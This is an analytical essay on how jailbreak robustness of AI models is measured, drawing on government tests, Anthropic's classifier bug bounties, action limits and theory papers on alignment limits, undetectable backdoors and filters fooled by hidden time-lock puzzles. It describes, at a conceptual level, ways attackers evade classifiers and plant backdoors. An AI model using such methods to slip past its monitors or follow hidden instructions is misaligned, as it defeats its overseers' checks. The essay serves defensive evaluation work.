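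The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

However, the two times are not directly comparable, because the expert only had to find and apply a public jailbreak for the first system but needed a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore excludes the time someone else spent developing the jailbreak. Once someone publishes the 7-hour jailbreak, the next attacker may also need only minutes. The time needed to develop an attack protects a system only while the attack stays secret, or if it stops working soon after publication.

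Progress was also uneven. The Institute found jailbreaks much faster for other kinds of harmful request, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to simple, publicly available attacks. Across the models in a public contest, general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The Institute attributes strong protection mainly to companies' effort. It expects novices to take far longer than its own experts to find jailbreaks, which matters if novices are the main worry.

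This pattern has continued in later models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had chosen. Penligent, a site that covers AI security, reports that the Institute also found such jailbreaks for GPT‑5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

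### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one model that checks requests to the main model and another that checks its answers. Developers write a "constitution", plain-language rules about what the main model may help with, and use it to generate training examples for the two checking models. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two checking models lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

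*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then identified two kinds of attack that this design missed. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in code words that look innocent to a classifier that can't see the question. Both work because the design checks requests and answers separately, so the researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its question.

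A later version of the system is cheaper to run and more accurate. A very small classifier, called a *probe*, monitors the main model's internal state as the model writes. When the probe detects something suspicious, a larger classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

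Cunningham and colleagues tested each version with people who could earn rewards for breaking it. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by reward-seekers |
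|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Questions and answers checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The falling rate is based on very few successful jailbreaks. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. That calculation treats attempts as independent, but testers learn as they go, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests.

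Total testing hours can also overstate how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, but the person who found its one serious jailbreak took 30 hours. Although no attacker can count on finding one that quickly, a developer has to expect that someone will if enough people try.

The result for the third system depended heavily on who tested it. Reward-seekers found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human work may therefore become a poor measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find, as people can increasingly pay for computation instead.

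Rewards for jailbreaks give another rough measure of robustness, in money. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a contest in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT‑5.5 to answer five biology questions. An unclaimed reward would suggest that the participants couldn't find a jailbreak with less than $25,000 worth of work. But only people OpenAI accepted could take part, and an attacker might value a jailbreak at far more.

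A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks like those they had found to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. A jailbreak that makes the model much worse at chemistry is less useful for making a weapon. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

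### Limits on actions

All the estimates above get worse for the defender as the attacker makes more attempts, but a limit on the system's actions holds however often the attacker tries. If an assistant's software has permission to read a calendar but not to change it, no number of injected instructions can make it delete an appointment. CaMeL provides a more flexible guarantee of this kind by checking where the data for each action came from.

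Limits can also cap the size of a loss they can't prevent. Suppose a purchasing agent may pay only approved suppliers, at most £50 at a time and ten times a day. An attacker who controls the model completely can waste at most £500 a day, and the money still goes to suppliers the company knows. The company can decide whether it can afford that loss without estimating how likely the attack is.

The limit has to be in software that the model can't override. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* illustrates the alternative, a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, which the model has to read and follow. In deliberately difficult office tasks, this policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. These reductions are useful, but a payment system that requires the user's approval for every transaction would block all unapproved ones,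 whatever the model did.

Such a system does not guarantee protection from harmful actions that its rules allow, such as buying the wrong printer, or from jailbreaks that only produce text. For jailbreaks, developers therefore rely mainly on measured failure rates and estimates of cost. Three theoretical results suggest that they can't get much more than this, but each depends on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

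### If bad behaviour remains possible

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf and colleagues argue that training which makes bad behaviour rare, without making it impossible, leaves a prompt that brings it back. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with a small weight $\alpha$ on the second. As the model reads a prompt made up of sentences $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the balance between them shifts:

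$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{\Pr(\text{good}\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s_i\mid s_{<i})}{P_{\text{good}}(s_i\mid s_{<i})}$$

Suppose $\alpha$, the model's initial probability of behaving like the bad writer, is one in a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are each ten times more typical of the bad writer than of the good one. After six sentences, the model is about equally likely to behave like either writer. After eight, it behaves like the bad writer about 99% of the time. If more training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more sentences to get the same result.

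The first premise, that $\alpha$ is above zero, is hard to avoid because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. But the argument also needs the model to keep treating the attacker's sentences as evidence about how it should behave. A model may learn that users sometimes write hostile things and that this shouldn't affect its own answers. Each ratio in the product would then be close to 1, and a longer prompt would achieve little. The models that failed earlier tests with long conversations had evidently not learned this fully, but the theorem doesn't rule out training that teaches it.

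The result also applies only to the model itself, so a limit on prompt length or a classifier that reads the answers could stop an attack that the model would not resist. The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists but not that an attacker can find it easily, so jailbreaks could still take years to discover.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes how a dishonest developer hired to train a classifier can add a check for a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the developer wants. The signature can fit into very small changes, so the developer can slightly alter any input to get the wrong answer.

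Without forging a digital signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, a customer who tests the classifier can't find an input that triggers the backdoor or distinguish the classifier from one without a backdoor, no matter how many queries they make. For some simple kinds of network, a supplier can also hide a backdoor from customers who can inspect all the weights. This is a severe problem for anyone who wants to certify a model from a supplier they don't trust.

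The result on undetectable backdoors requires someone to have planted the backdoor, and its proof for inspected weights doesn't cover the large networks in current use. It also leaves open the possibility that a customer can remove a backdoor without finding it, as in randomised smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier $f$, including one with a backdoor. A customer who can't tell whether $f$ has a backdoor can still build the smoothed classifier $g$ from it and certify that no small change to an input will alter $g$'s answer.

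### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines external filters that check a model's prompts or answers. Its main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but takes a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

There are usually many harmless ways to write a prompt, so an attacker can hide a message in the choice between them. Ball and colleagues use this method to hide a puzzle whose solution is a harmful instruction. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

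The theorem assumes that the filter does much less computation than the model, that it cannot see inside the model, and that the model decodes and obeys such prompts. The researchers built their model to do this, and admit that its behaviour is contrived. So the theorem rules out a filtering method that works for every model, but it doesn't rule out a good filter for a particular model that nobody designed to defeat it.

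The researchers reply that flaws that looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The gap between model and filter is real. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or code that its weaker monitor doesn't understand.

Developers can avoid the second premise, as Anthropic's probe does by reading the guarded model's internal state. If the model has to decode a hidden request before answering, the decoded request may be visible there. The probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses work the model has already done. Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't apply to the probe, but there is still no guarantee that the probe will recognise the request.

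Their second result shows that a model could produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even a filter that does more computation than the model. The proof assumes that harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. The result doesn't apply to a filter that looks for something easy to recognise, such as a particular password written out in full.

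### What a robustness claim should contain

A claim that other people can check has five parts:

1. **The class of attack.** "Resists jailbreaks" is too broad. Cunningham and colleagues tested for universal jailbreaks on eight questions about weapons, so their result doesn't cover hacking or a jailbreak that answers a single question.
2. **The attacker's access and budget.** This includes whether the attacker sees the weights or only the answers, how many attempts they get, and whether they can use automated tools. The outside experts' success against Anthropic's third system shows why this matters.
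3. **The measured failure rate, with the number of trials.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That figure alone doesn't show how Astra does against someone who keeps trying. The system card's tests with an adaptive attacker are closer to what a customer needs, because they count Astra as successful only if it withstands every attempt, and repeat this for larger numbers of attempts.
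4. **The date and the version.** A new attack can make an old result worthless, and so can an update to the system. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT‑5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version.
5. **What happens after a failure.** The developer should say how it will notice a successful attack, how quickly it will respond, and what the attacker could do in the meantime.

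For Anthropic's final system, a claim might read: "In tests published in January 2026, people seeking rewards made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They could send requests but not see the weights. One attack got answers to more than five questions, and none got answers to all eight." This claim lacks the fifth part and is much weaker than a guarantee, but a reader can use it to judge whether their own attackers are likely to be more persistent or better equipped than these testers.

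OpenAI can point to its practice of fixing and retesting reported jailbreaks. A developer that releases a model's weights can't promise the same, because it can't patch copies that users have already downloaded. Those users can also remove the model's refusals with retraining that takes little compute, and they can switch off any separate classifiers.
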